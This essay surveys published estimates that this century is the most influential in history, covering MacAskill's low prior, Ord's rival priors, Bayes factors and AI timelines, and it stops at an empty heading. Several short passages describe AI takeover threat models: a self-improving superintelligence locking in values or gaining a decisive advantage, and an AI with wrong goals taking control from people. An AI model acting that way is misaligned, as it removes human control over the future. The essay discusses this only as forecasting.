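# How likely is it that this century is the most influential in history? Published estimates and the effect of AI forecasts

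## What the estimates are about

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time ever, meaning that people alive now can do more to shape the long-run future than anyone before or after them. Since 2019 several philosophers and philanthropists have estimated the probability that it is true, usually taking "now" to mean this century. Their figures run from 0.1 per cent to about 30 per cent. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, gave the low estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent in MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He added that the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the high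 estimate in 2021, a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century.

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 300, even though MacAskill and Karnofsky knew each other's arguments (MacAskill's post thanks Karnofsky as one of its main influences). They may disagree about the facts, especially about AI, or they may have started from different probabilities before looking at any facts. They may also have been estimating the probability of different claims.

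### Parfit's claim

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important part, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". He argued that the discoveries of the last two centuries had made the world change faster than ever, and that people would soon have even greater power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. He concluded that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history.

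He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, which the EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry quotes at length. He now thought it fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only humans could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe, not just of humanity.

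Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries, not this one in particular, and he never attached a number to it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, a 2020 working paper that became a book chapter in 2022, MacAskill points out that Parfit's written work simply asserts the claim while discussing other things. The only argument MacAskill could find is in the talk, where Parfit says that asteroids and other dangers could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the period before people settle elsewhere is the most dangerous. MacAskill guesses, from what Parfit seemed to think about humanity's chances of survival, that Parfit would have given the hypothesis a probability of more than 10 per cent.

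### Spending now or later

Most people who have tried to estimate the probability are longtermists. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in judging what to do. MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote a standard defence of its strong form. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* divides this defence into two theses, one about how valuable actions are and one about what people ought to do.

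Longtermism and the hinge of history hypothesis are separate claims, though the same people tend to believe both. In 2019, MacAskill's impression was that many longtermists he knew would give the hypothesis a probability above 30 per cent. He doesn't think longtermism commits them to it. The argument that it does is that if people can affect the distant future only at some special moment, longtermism has practical force only for those who live then. MacAskill replies that the stakes are so large that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the decisive time could be enough to make long-run effects outweigh short-run ones. Living at a fairly influential time might also be enough. And someone who is certain that nothing useful can be done today can still save so that others can act later.

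That last option is why longtermists care whether the present is special. MacAskill calculates that money invested at a real return of 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Some of that only matches growth in the world economy, but if the return exceeds the economy's growth rate by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy still grows sevenfold. Two centuries is a negligible delay to someone who cares about the next billion years. This creates a presumption in favour of waiting, and a good way to overturn it is to show that resources can do far more good today than later. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the chapter explains that people who think our best opportunities are much better than any to come have a reason to spend as soon as possible.

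"Saving" here covers more than money, since MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that the standard case for longtermism concentrates on a small set of risks to the far future. They also consider a wider set of options, including patient philanthropy, which means saving in order to give later.

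The practical question also explains why MacAskill asks about the present generation, whereas Parfit spoke of centuries. A donor today has the same reason to save for the most influential time whether it is a hundred or a thousand years away. A low probability does not justify doing nothing about present dangers. In 2019 MacAskill thought it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true, whether they gave it a probability of 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He expected the probability to affect the split between reducing near-term risks and passing resources on.

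### Influential times and pivotal times

For this choice, MacAskill needed a measure he called influentialness, which he defines as how much expected good one can do by directly spending, rather than investing, a unit of resources at a given time. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one in ten chance of saving a thousand lives counts as saving a hundred. The earlier post defines the term comparatively. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, on condition that they spend it directly. Since money is hard to compare across millennia, MacAskill suggested using a megajoule of stored energy as the unit, which might be grain in the past and oil today.

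The measure is influence per unit of resources. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have been able to do more then.

How influential a time is also depends on what people know. MacAskill gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of finding this out. In MacAskill's terms, this person lives at a pivotal time, because what happens then matters greatly, but not at an influential one, because the hunter-gatherer could not turn resources into expected good by acting on the opportunity. Similarly, the present could be pivotal without being the most influential time if people now are too ignorant of the consequences of their actions, or too confused about what is valuable, to use the opportunity.

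Greater knowledge can therefore outweigh better opportunities. Suppose a donor today has a 60 per cent chance of finding the right use for some resources, and a successor would have an 80 per cent chance. If the right use is worth 1 and any other use is worth 0, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.8. Passing the resources on is worthwhile as long as doing so loses less than 0.2 units of expected value.

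Other authors use other definitions. For example, Andreas Mogensen objects in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill's full statement of the hypothesis assumes a vast future population, whereas Parfit had in mind a time when survival is in doubt.

### Two ways the claim could be true

MacAskill knows of two broad views that would imply the hypothesis or something close to it. The first is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. In the best-known version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI system repeatedly improves its own intelligence, getting better at doing so each time, until, perhaps within days or weeks, it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The values of whoever controls it, or its own goals if people have failed to control it, then determine what happens to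 all the resources civilisation could ever reach. MacAskill credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the values of the next, by AI or perhaps by genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. Karnofsky, in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, likewise imagines stable civilisations with "locked in" values, run by AI systems or digital people, that fill the galaxy for billions of years. For this century to be the most influential on any of these accounts, lock-in has to happen soon and last, and people alive beforehand must be able to affect which values are locked in.

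The second view is the time of perils, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the term in 1994. On this view, the period began with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens will make it worse, but within a few centuries the risk will fall to a very low level because people will either have become wise enough to handle their technology or have spread to other planets. The view depends on this fall in risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, the chance of getting through the next hundred would be about one in 80 million, and there would be almost no long future to protect. If the risk rose later, the later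 time might matter more. MacAskill adds that high risk is not enough and that people today must also be unusually well placed to reduce it, perhaps because so few others are trying.

The time-of-perils and lock-in views overlap. Ord attributed almost two-thirds of his one-in-six risk estimate to AI that does not share human goals, so much of his case for the time-of-perils view depends on the same technology as the lock-in view.

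### Credences and Bayes factors

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The prior is the credence before taking some body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. What connects them is the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds, where the odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

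posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

(A footnote in MacAskill's chapter gives a different formula for the Bayes factor, which is in fact the formula for the posterior odds. His calculations use the standard meaning.)

In one example from the 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that people at the hinge of history would be certain to see signs that they were living there. People at other times would sometimes see such signs too, because a world war or the founding of a religion can look like the turning point of history to those who live through it. He supposes that this happens in one century out of a hundred. Seeing the signs is then 1/0.01 = 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A prior of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999. Multiplying these by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99,999, or a posterior of about 1 in 1,000.

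For someone with a prior of 1 in 100, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 100 to 99, which gives a posterior of just over 50 per cent. The two people agree about the strength of the evidence, but their posteriors differ by a factor of about 500. This is why much of the dispute over the published figures is about the prior.

### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

Most of the evidence in dispute concerns AI, and the authors who rely on it tend to speak of transformative AI rather than of machines that match or exceed people in everything. In Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the term means, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three alternatives, any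 one of which is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at a cost similar to that of employing people.
- Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

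Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so a system could qualify through its work in a few fields of science while lacking many human abilities. This makes it a looser category than artificial general intelligence (a machine able to perform any intellectual task a person can) or superintelligence (an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest). By 2021 Karnofsky was using even looser wording. He wrote of AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and his main case was the automation of scientific research. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, partly because it is unclear what would count as a radical change to society, welfare, wealth or power.

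An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. People often report only one or two points from it. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, while saying that the only defensible position was one of very high uncertainty. The stated level matters as much as the date, because someone who expects AI to automate most research by 2040 may expect superintelligence almost immediately afterwards or much later.

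A takeoff is fast if the gap between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI is short, which can mean anything from days to a few years depending on the author. The usual proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems sooner. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. A very fast takeoff makes that more plausible because rivals would have little time to catch up, while a slower one would give more people a chance to respond. The date when transformative AI arrives doesn't determine the speed of takeoff, since it could arrive next year and improve gradually, or arrive in 2090 and far exceed human abilities within a week.

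## The very low estimate: MacAskill's case from 2019 to 2022

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (September 2019), MacAskill wanted to separate longtermism from the high probabilities that many longtermists gave the hinge of history hypothesis. He offered an alternative, outside-view longtermism. Taking an outside view means judging a case by base rates and broad trends, while taking an inside view means relying on a detailed model of how the case works. Outside-view longtermists care about the distant future as much as other longtermists do, but they expect past trends to continue and so doubt that the present is exceptional.

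MacAskill's main argument is Bayesian. He starts with a very low prior and concludes that the evidence is not strong enough to raise the probability very far.

### A million centuries

MacAskill based his prior on a rough estimate of the number of centuries to come. He took a trillion years from now, about when the last stars will form naturally, as an early date for the end of time, and gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving until then. A trillion years is 10 billion centuries, so he used 0.01 per cent of that, or 1 million, as a lower bound on the expected number of centuries to come. If each of a million centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a 1 in 1 million chance.

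He thought this was too low in one respect, because people in later centuries have less future left to affect, which makes the last century a much weaker candidate than the first. He therefore tried spreading the probability evenly over only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which leaves 100,000 centuries and a prior of 1 in 100,000. He used this figure in the rest of the argument, but said it was very rough and that he did not know the right prior.

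William Kiely pointed out in the comments that there is a mistake in the step from a million expected centuries to a prior of 1 in 1 million. MacAskill averaged the possible lengths of history and then calculated the chance from that average, but he should have calculated the chance for each length and then averaged the chances. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to last 10 centuries or 1,990. The average length is 1,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 1,000. But the chance is 1 in 10 if history is short and 1 in 1,990 if it is long, which averages to about 1 in 20. MacAskill replied, "I think I messed up this bit", and added a correction to the post in March 2020.

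Under the corrected prior, if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the probability that this is the most influential one is 1/n. The overall probability then depends on how long one expects civilisation to last, and it could be fairly high because short histories contribute so much to the average. MacAskill responded by narrowing the claim to say both that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead, since longtermists care most about worlds where a huge future is possible. It is much easier to be the most influential person in a civilisation that soon dies out, but it matters much less. The prior for the narrower claim remains tiny. Ord and Mogensen both object to setting the prior this way, and Ord's own method gives a starting probability of up to 5 per cent.

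### The self-sampling assumption

The 1/n rule follows from the self-sampling assumption, Bostrom's name for the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the people who ever live. In his 2022 chapter, MacAskill uses a version by the philosopher Teru Thomas, in which a rational agent's priors "locate him uniformly at random within each possible world". So if m out of n people have some property, and you know nothing else about yourself, the probability that you are one of them is m/n. For example, about 5.4 million people live in Scotland, so the prior probability that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill thinks the same rule should apply to influence as to funniness or strength.

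Because the rule applies only "within each possible world", it spreads a person's probability evenly over the people in one world but doesn't determine how likely worlds with many people are compared with worlds with few. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which makes worlds with larger populations more probable. MacAskill accepts this assumption, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he fixes the size of the population before asking who is most influential.

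MacAskill sets his prior as if people knew nothing else about themselves, but they also know that they live on one planet and, if civilisation has a long future, very near its beginning. He treats this knowledge as evidence to bring in after setting the prior. He told commenters that it mattered little whether one called it evidence or built it into the prior, as long as one took it into account somewhere.

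### The ordered deck of cards

People often come to believe things that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who see the cards dealt face up believe the order they see. MacAskill therefore had to explain why the hinge of history hypothesis was different, and his reason was that it is "fishy" as well as unlikely.

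A well-shuffled pack is as likely to come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, as in any other particular order. But a perfect order, unlike a random-looking one, has a plausible explanation other than chance, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if the prior probability of that was only 1 in 1,000, it would now be about 10^65 times as likely as the chance explanation, assuming an unshuffled pack would be in order.

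MacAskill compares seeming to live at the hinge of history to seeing the ordered pack of cards. The rival explanation is that one has reasoned badly. People who reason badly about these matters could easily conclude that they live at the most influential time, but very few people who reason well would, because very few people live then. Reaching that conclusion is therefore a reason to distrust one's reasoning, while concluding that one lives in the 1,047th most influential century would not be.

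The force of this depends on how well people judge the long-run importance of events, and MacAskill thought they judged it badly, partly because current events are more vivid than future ones. People who want more action against extinction, himself included, would be pleased if others thought the risk was high, so they may overstate it unintentionally. He also listed technologies that people had feared too much, including trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops, though he admitted that these were anecdotes. In the chapter he adds the example of Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states at once because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

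One commenter on the 2019 post replied that people have also made the opposite mistake, denying that they lived in a special period when they did. Lucretius thought many arts were still developing in his time because the world was young. Newton thought inventions were multiplying because humanity was recovering after comets had destroyed earlier civilisations. MacAskill answered that people's failure to notice important times gives no reason to trust a claim to have found one. That is correct, but it also matters how often people have wrongly claimed to live at an important time. Another commenter suspected that most people before about 1500 saw history as stagnant or cyclical. If so, such false claims were rare, and the impression of living at the hinge is better evidence than MacAskill allowed.

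MacAskill also considered an exotic rival explanation. Our descendants might run simulations of the past, and they would probably simulate the most influential period far more often than others, just as historians today study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. People who seem to live at the hinge would then be especially likely to be in a simulation, where reducing extinction risk would probably achieve much less. Shulman replied that this does not much affect what to do. If the real people at the hinge can influence 10^60 future lives, and their descendants simulate them 10^50 times, the originals and the copies will make the same choice because they think alike, and that choice will matter far more through the originals' influence than through anything in the copies' own lives. MacAskill agreed that this might well be right, but thought simulations could still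 shift priorities. If people at the most influential time were 1,000 times less likely to be real than people at the twentieth most influential, but had less than 1,000 times their influence, the possibility of living at the twentieth would deserve more attention than before. He put little weight on simulations himself, and thought it more likely that some of the detailed arguments for the hinge were not very strong.

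### From the prior to 0.1 to 1 per cent

Moving from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of 1 in 10 requires a Bayes factor of about 10,000. MacAskill compares this with a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance. Under certain assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3. A factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments for value lock-in and the time of perils are informal and concern the future, and in 2019 few outside critics had examined them closely. MacAskill could not see why they should count for thousands of times as much as a good trial.

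His worked example uses a Bayes factor of 100, which gives a posterior of about 1 in 1,000. That factor rests on his guess that only one century in a hundred shows false signs of being the hinge. He thought this was conservative, since the candidates include the lifetimes of Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If ten centuries in a hundred showed false signs, the Bayes factor would fall to 10 and the posterior to about 1 in 10,000.

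MacAskill reported a posterior of 0.1 to 1 per cent. Its lower end matches the result of this calculation, but in the footnote he instead bases the range on several outside-view facts that favour the hypothesis: people today live early in history, on a single planet, in close contact with each other and during unusually fast growth. Raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 1,000, ten times the one in the example. MacAskill did not explain how his reported range relates to the calculation.

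MacAskill repeated this range in January 2020 in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He confirmed that it was his estimate after taking the outside-view facts into account. He also said that it made little difference whether the prior was one in a million, a billion or a trillion, because a lower prior brings a correspondingly larger update. A larger total number of people, past and future, makes any one of them less likely to be the most influential, but it also makes it more remarkable to be among the first.

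If living early cancels most of the tiny prior, the posterior depends mainly on how likely the most influential time is to come early. Someone who is nearly certain that it falls within the next few centuries can start from the same prior as MacAskill and end up with a far higher probability. The prior therefore matters less than it seems to in the 2019 post, where the conclusion appears to depend almost entirely on it. Wiblin complained in the interview that it was suspicious for so much to depend on the prior.

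In the interview, MacAskill also said it would be useful to have a posterior that leaves out Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments about AI, because it would show how strong those arguments need to be. If his estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent leaves them out, it is a starting point for assessing the case from AI. In the post, however, he had called the estimate his posterior without that qualification.

Greg Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that on MacAskill's reasoning even people who do live at the hinge shouldn't believe it, since their evidence will rarely be strong enough. Altruists who save their money until they are confident they live at the hinge may therefore never spend it. Lewis suggested that a rise to 1 per cent might be reason enough to drop everything else, if nobody expected a figure that high again for thousands of years. MacAskill agreed that one can act on a low probability,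 but not that this would justify ignoring the future. He argued that anyone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance now should expect to think so again in 50 or 100 years, and he preferred a mixture of spending and saving.

### Other figures from January 2020

The interview also covered existential risk. MacAskill's estimate for this century had fallen from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. He explained that the higher figure was never really his own, since he had been deferring to other people, Ord in particular, and had only begun to form his own view when he started writing a book on longtermism. He gave several reasons for thinking the risk was somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent:

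- He would not put the risk over the last century above 0.1 per cent, and one might expect the future to resemble the past.
- It would be worth many trillions of dollars to the United States to reduce the risk by one percentage point, even if it cared only about its present citizens, so governments have a very strong incentive to prevent a catastrophe.
- Societies tend to be too cautious about new technologies that could kill many people.
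- Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a chance of roughly 0.5 per cent that a catastrophe would kill more than 95 per cent of people by the end of the century.

He thought about 90 per cent of the remaining risk came from wartime, when countries are more likely to do something very stupid.

Wiblin found this plausible for everything except AI. He thought there was well over a 1 per cent chance that an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone or take control from people. MacAskill replied that Bostrom's best-known arguments came from before the boom in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and did not seem to apply to it. He said that developers train a system gradually from a weak starting point, and can watch it and switch it off if it misbehaves. He was judging the AI of January 2020, and later changed his view.

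Someone who puts existential risk at only 1 per cent has less reason to believe that we are living in a time of perils. But the 1 per cent is not a second estimate of the probability that the hinge of history hypothesis is true, because high existential risk alone would not make this century the most influential.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued in the comments that economic growth sped up greatly after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that the chance of another such change within a century was certainly more than 10 per cent. MacAskill put it at about 10 per cent. This is at least ten times his probability for the hinge of history hypothesis, so he evidently thought a growth revolution would probably not make this the most influential century. One reason he gave is that people living through the earlier revolutions would not have known how to use them to improve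 the distant future. Another is that fast change upsets long-term plans. For example, if technology had stood still, the choice between the video formats VHS and Betamax might have mattered for thousands of years, but DVDs made it irrelevant within a few years.

Wiblin ended up less sceptical than his guest. He thought 0.1 to 1 per cent was too low and expected the debate to settle on something more like 10 per cent.

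### The published chapter

In the chapter, which appeared in a book on Parfit's legacy, MacAskill asks about people instead of centuries. His hypothesis is now that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests taking "among the very most influential" to mean in the top million. He switched to people because those alive at the same time have very different opportunities. Even if this is the most influential century, a farmer in the Central African Republic has no way to use the opportunities it offers.

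MacAskill assumes the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With a billion people per century, a tenth of today's level, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settles 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, with the same population around each, the total is about a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion people are to come, the probability is one in 100 million.

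The table shows how much the change of claim matters. The last two columns apply the formula for posterior odds to each prior.

| Claim | Assumed future | Prior | Posterior with a Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor needed to reach 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential century (2019) | 1 million centuries | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 110,000 |
| Most influential century (2019) | first tenth of those centuries | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 11,000 |
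| Among the million most influential people (2022) | 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1 million | about 11 million |
| Among the million most influential people (2022) | a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | about 1 in 10,000 trillion | about 10^17 |

MacAskill gives no posterior probability in the chapter. He concludes only that the hypothesis is "quite unlikely to be true" and doesn't deserve significant credence. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a commentary on the EA Forum, describes the lack of numbers as regrettable. The 2019 estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent can't be used instead, because it was for a different claim.

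In the chapter, MacAskill also drops the adjustment for living early. In 2019, he had raised the prior tenfold because later people have less future to affect. He now points out that the first person has only twice as many people ahead of them as the median person does, so living early makes little difference when the prior is so small.

MacAskill gives more space to two arguments in favour of the hypothesis. One is that everyone still lives on a single planet. This makes civilisation easier to destroy, and it also keeps civilisation small, so each person has a larger share of its resources and can communicate quickly with everyone else. He thinks this makes the hypothesis much more probable, but he lists several limits. The chance of an asteroid collision that threatens civilisation is only about 1 in 100 million a year, and settling a second planet would give little protection against a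 hostile superintelligence. People may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case this century shares its advantage with hundreds of others.

The other argument, which he considers the strongest, is that growth is unusually fast and cannot stay that way. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So someone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the same 10,000 years as the present. MacAskill goes no further, objecting that this doesn't single out the present century. But dividing the 10 per cent evenly among a hundred centuries gives 0.1 per cent for each, the bottom of his 2019 range. Someone who gave the fast-growth period 50 per cent, and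 expected growth to slow within ten centuries, would get 5 per cent by the same method. Neither calculation uses the figure of a trillion trillion future people.

Lewis had also argued that a donor doesn't need to compare the present with all of history, since nobody can send money to the year one million. MacAskill accepts this and considers a narrower hypothesis, that we are among the most influential people out of those who will live in the next 1,000 years. He finds this far more plausible before considering the evidence, but still unlikely. The EA Forum commentary roughly estimates that if there will be one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years when altruists should spend instead of saving, the prior probability of living in it is 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50. Raising that to 10 per cent would take a Bayes factor of between 5 and 6, which by MacAskill's comparison is about twice that of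 a single trial with a p-value of 0.05.

MacAskill has two replies. He thinks the arguments from a single planet and fast growth support the next few centuries about equally, so they do little to favour this one. He also says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence implies that the present is close to the most influential time ever, so anyone who finds this too implausible to believe has to reject the account. The second reply gives the original hypothesis some practical importance, but that reply holds only if the very low prior is right.

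### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's other main argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that comparable people have become more influential over time, mostly because they have had more knowledge and better opportunities. Both should keep improving, so he expects people to whom we could pass our resources to be more influential than we are.

To test the first claim, he imagines a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give away. This person would have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and would have regarded slavery as natural. They would have known nothing about most threats to humanity's survival, and could have done nothing about them anyway. MacAskill would rather they had left the money to us. He finds the case of a donor in 1920 or 1970 less clear-cut but reaches the same conclusion, since nobody had described nuclear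 winter before the 1980s and population ethics became a serious subject only after Parfit's book of 1984. He then lists questions that people still can't answer but future donors may be able to, such as how AI will develop, whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

This doesn't mean altruists should wait forever, because MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and every delay leaves less of the future to improve.

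Shulman disputed the historical claim in the comments on the 2019 post. He noted that the founders of computing had discussed the dangers of AI and that scientists had worried about engineered plagues long before 1990. He thought one more altruist might well have done much more to reduce existential risk in 1960 than in 2019, because hardly anyone else was working on it and starting a field achieves more than enlarging it by 1 per cent. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill conceded that people in the 1950s could have known about both risks, but he thought they would probably have worked on nuclear war. On Ord's figures, AI was about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, so MacAskill thought it would still have been better to save the money. This reply relies on Ord's estimate of AI risk, although MacAskill himself then put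 the risk from all causes at about 1 per cent.

The argument also depends on moral progress, which MacAskill considers the most important difference between 1600 and today. The EA Forum commentary suggests that there may be only moral fashions, and that recent societies seem better to us because their views are closer to ours. MacAskill had recognised the problem in 2019. If there are no moral truths to discover, a Victorian might reasonably have preferred to spend money promoting Victorian values at once, however badly, rather than leave it to people with different values.

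Mogensen makes a more basic objection. It is surprising that later people could have more influence than earlier ones, since the past affects the future and not the other way round. He thinks the claim can be true only because MacAskill's definition of influentialness leaves out the good that people can do by investing. Much of what people in 1600 could do for us was to change the knowledge, wealth and aims of their successors, which could be called investment. So the argument needs a clear line between spending and investing, and Mogensen can't find one. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, yet he also says that people in 1600 may have had one great opportunity for direct influence, which was to shape lasting values through religious institutions. It is hard to see why winning people over to altruism should be investment if winning them over to other values is direct spending.

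Mogensen points out that MacAskill can't define investing in the obvious way, as using resources for the sake of the distant future. Everything longtermists do would then be investment, and there would be no question of whether they should spend or invest.

He also thinks that MacAskill should compare direct spending with investing at each date, rather than compare direct spending at different dates. Suppose a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 20 today. If investing a unit also did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 20 today, the two options were equally good at both dates, and the increase gives a present-day donor no reason to prefer saving.

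MacAskill has a possible answer to this last point. If direct spending does more good as time goes on, saving and spending can be equally good only if enough of the saved money is lost or ends up with people who use it badly. In the comments on the 2019 post, he estimated that the chance of losing a small fund, including to people with worse values, was below 2 per cent a year, and so lower than the return on the investment. Another commenter thought this was far too optimistic. The limited data he knew of suggested that 11 to 18 per cent of people in two groups had drifted away from their values each year over five years, and he guessed that charities typically keep to their founders' aims for about ten years after the founders leave. With a 5 per cent annual return, a fund that loses 2 per cent a year still grows, but one that loses 11 per cent shrinks by more than half in little over a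 decade.

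## The case for a much higher starting probability

Toby Ord agreed with MacAskill that the available evidence could not raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a high one, but he objected to starting that low. He argued in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that the uniform prior, which makes every century equally likely to be the most influential, was the wrong choice, and that a reasonable alternative would give this century a 2.5 or 5 per cent chance before considering the evidence. This surprised MacAskill, who had assumed that he and his critics disagreed mainly about the arguments for value lock-in and the time of perils.

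### A prior that declines over time

A uniform prior needs an end date, because probability can't be spread evenly over an endless series of centuries, and Ord thought any choice of end date was somewhat arbitrary. He preferred a prior that gives later centuries less probability. He also argued for this on the grounds that extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and an early one rules out a later one. A decisive event of this kind can therefore happen in the 5,000th century only if the first 4,999 pass without one.

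How fast the probability declines depends on the chance of such an event in any one century, given that none has happened yet. If people knew this chance and it never changed, the probability of the event first happening in a given century would fall exponentially. If they don't know it, the probability falls more slowly, because every century that passes without the event is a sign that the chance is low. The best-known treatment of this problem is Laplace's rule of succession, in which the unknown chance p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The rule follows in a few steps:

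- For a particular p, the probability that n centuries pass without the event is (1 − p)^n.
- The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1).
- By the same reasoning, the probability that n + 1 centuries pass without the event is 1/(n + 2).
- Once n centuries have passed without it, the probability that the next one does too is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2).
- That leaves a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the event happens in the next century.

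Ord preferred the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and near 1 than to those in between. Both priors are Beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b. After n centuries without the event, the chance of it happening in the next century is a/(a + b + n). Laplace's rule sets both parameters to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to ½, which gives 1/(2n + 2). This is about half of Laplace's figure, so Ord's choice made his own case slightly harder.

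*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and Ord assumed that no such event had happened in that time. Laplace's rule then gives 1 in 2,002 for this century, and the Jeffreys version gives 1 in 4,002. He rounded these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, since the extra 2 only reflects how one divides time into periods. The larger figure is 50 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 but still only 0.05 per cent.

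### Counting people instead of centuries

Most of the increase comes from Ord's next step, which was to measure history in lives instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. On that measure, the next century is about a twentieth of human history so far instead of a two-thousandth, which gives Ord's probabilities of 5 per cent under Laplace's rule and 2.5 per cent under the Jeffreys prior. He thought the available evidence could easily raise them above 10 per cent, and the arithmetic supports him. Reaching 10 per cent requires a Bayes factor of about 2 from 5 per cent or about 4 from 2.5 per cent, and MacAskill assigns a factor of 3 to a single good trial.

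The result depends a lot on what one counts. Another commenter calculated that counting years of life instead of lives would give between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7. Switching from centuries to people changes the answer by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 2 for switching between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors.

MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people. But while a crowded century is more likely to contain a decisive event, it is also harder for any one person to influence, so he preferred to ask how likely a person is to be among the most influential. With a uniform prior over 100 billion people, the chance of being among the 100,000 most influential is 1 in a million. He later built his chapter around a question of this kind.

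### First times and greatest times

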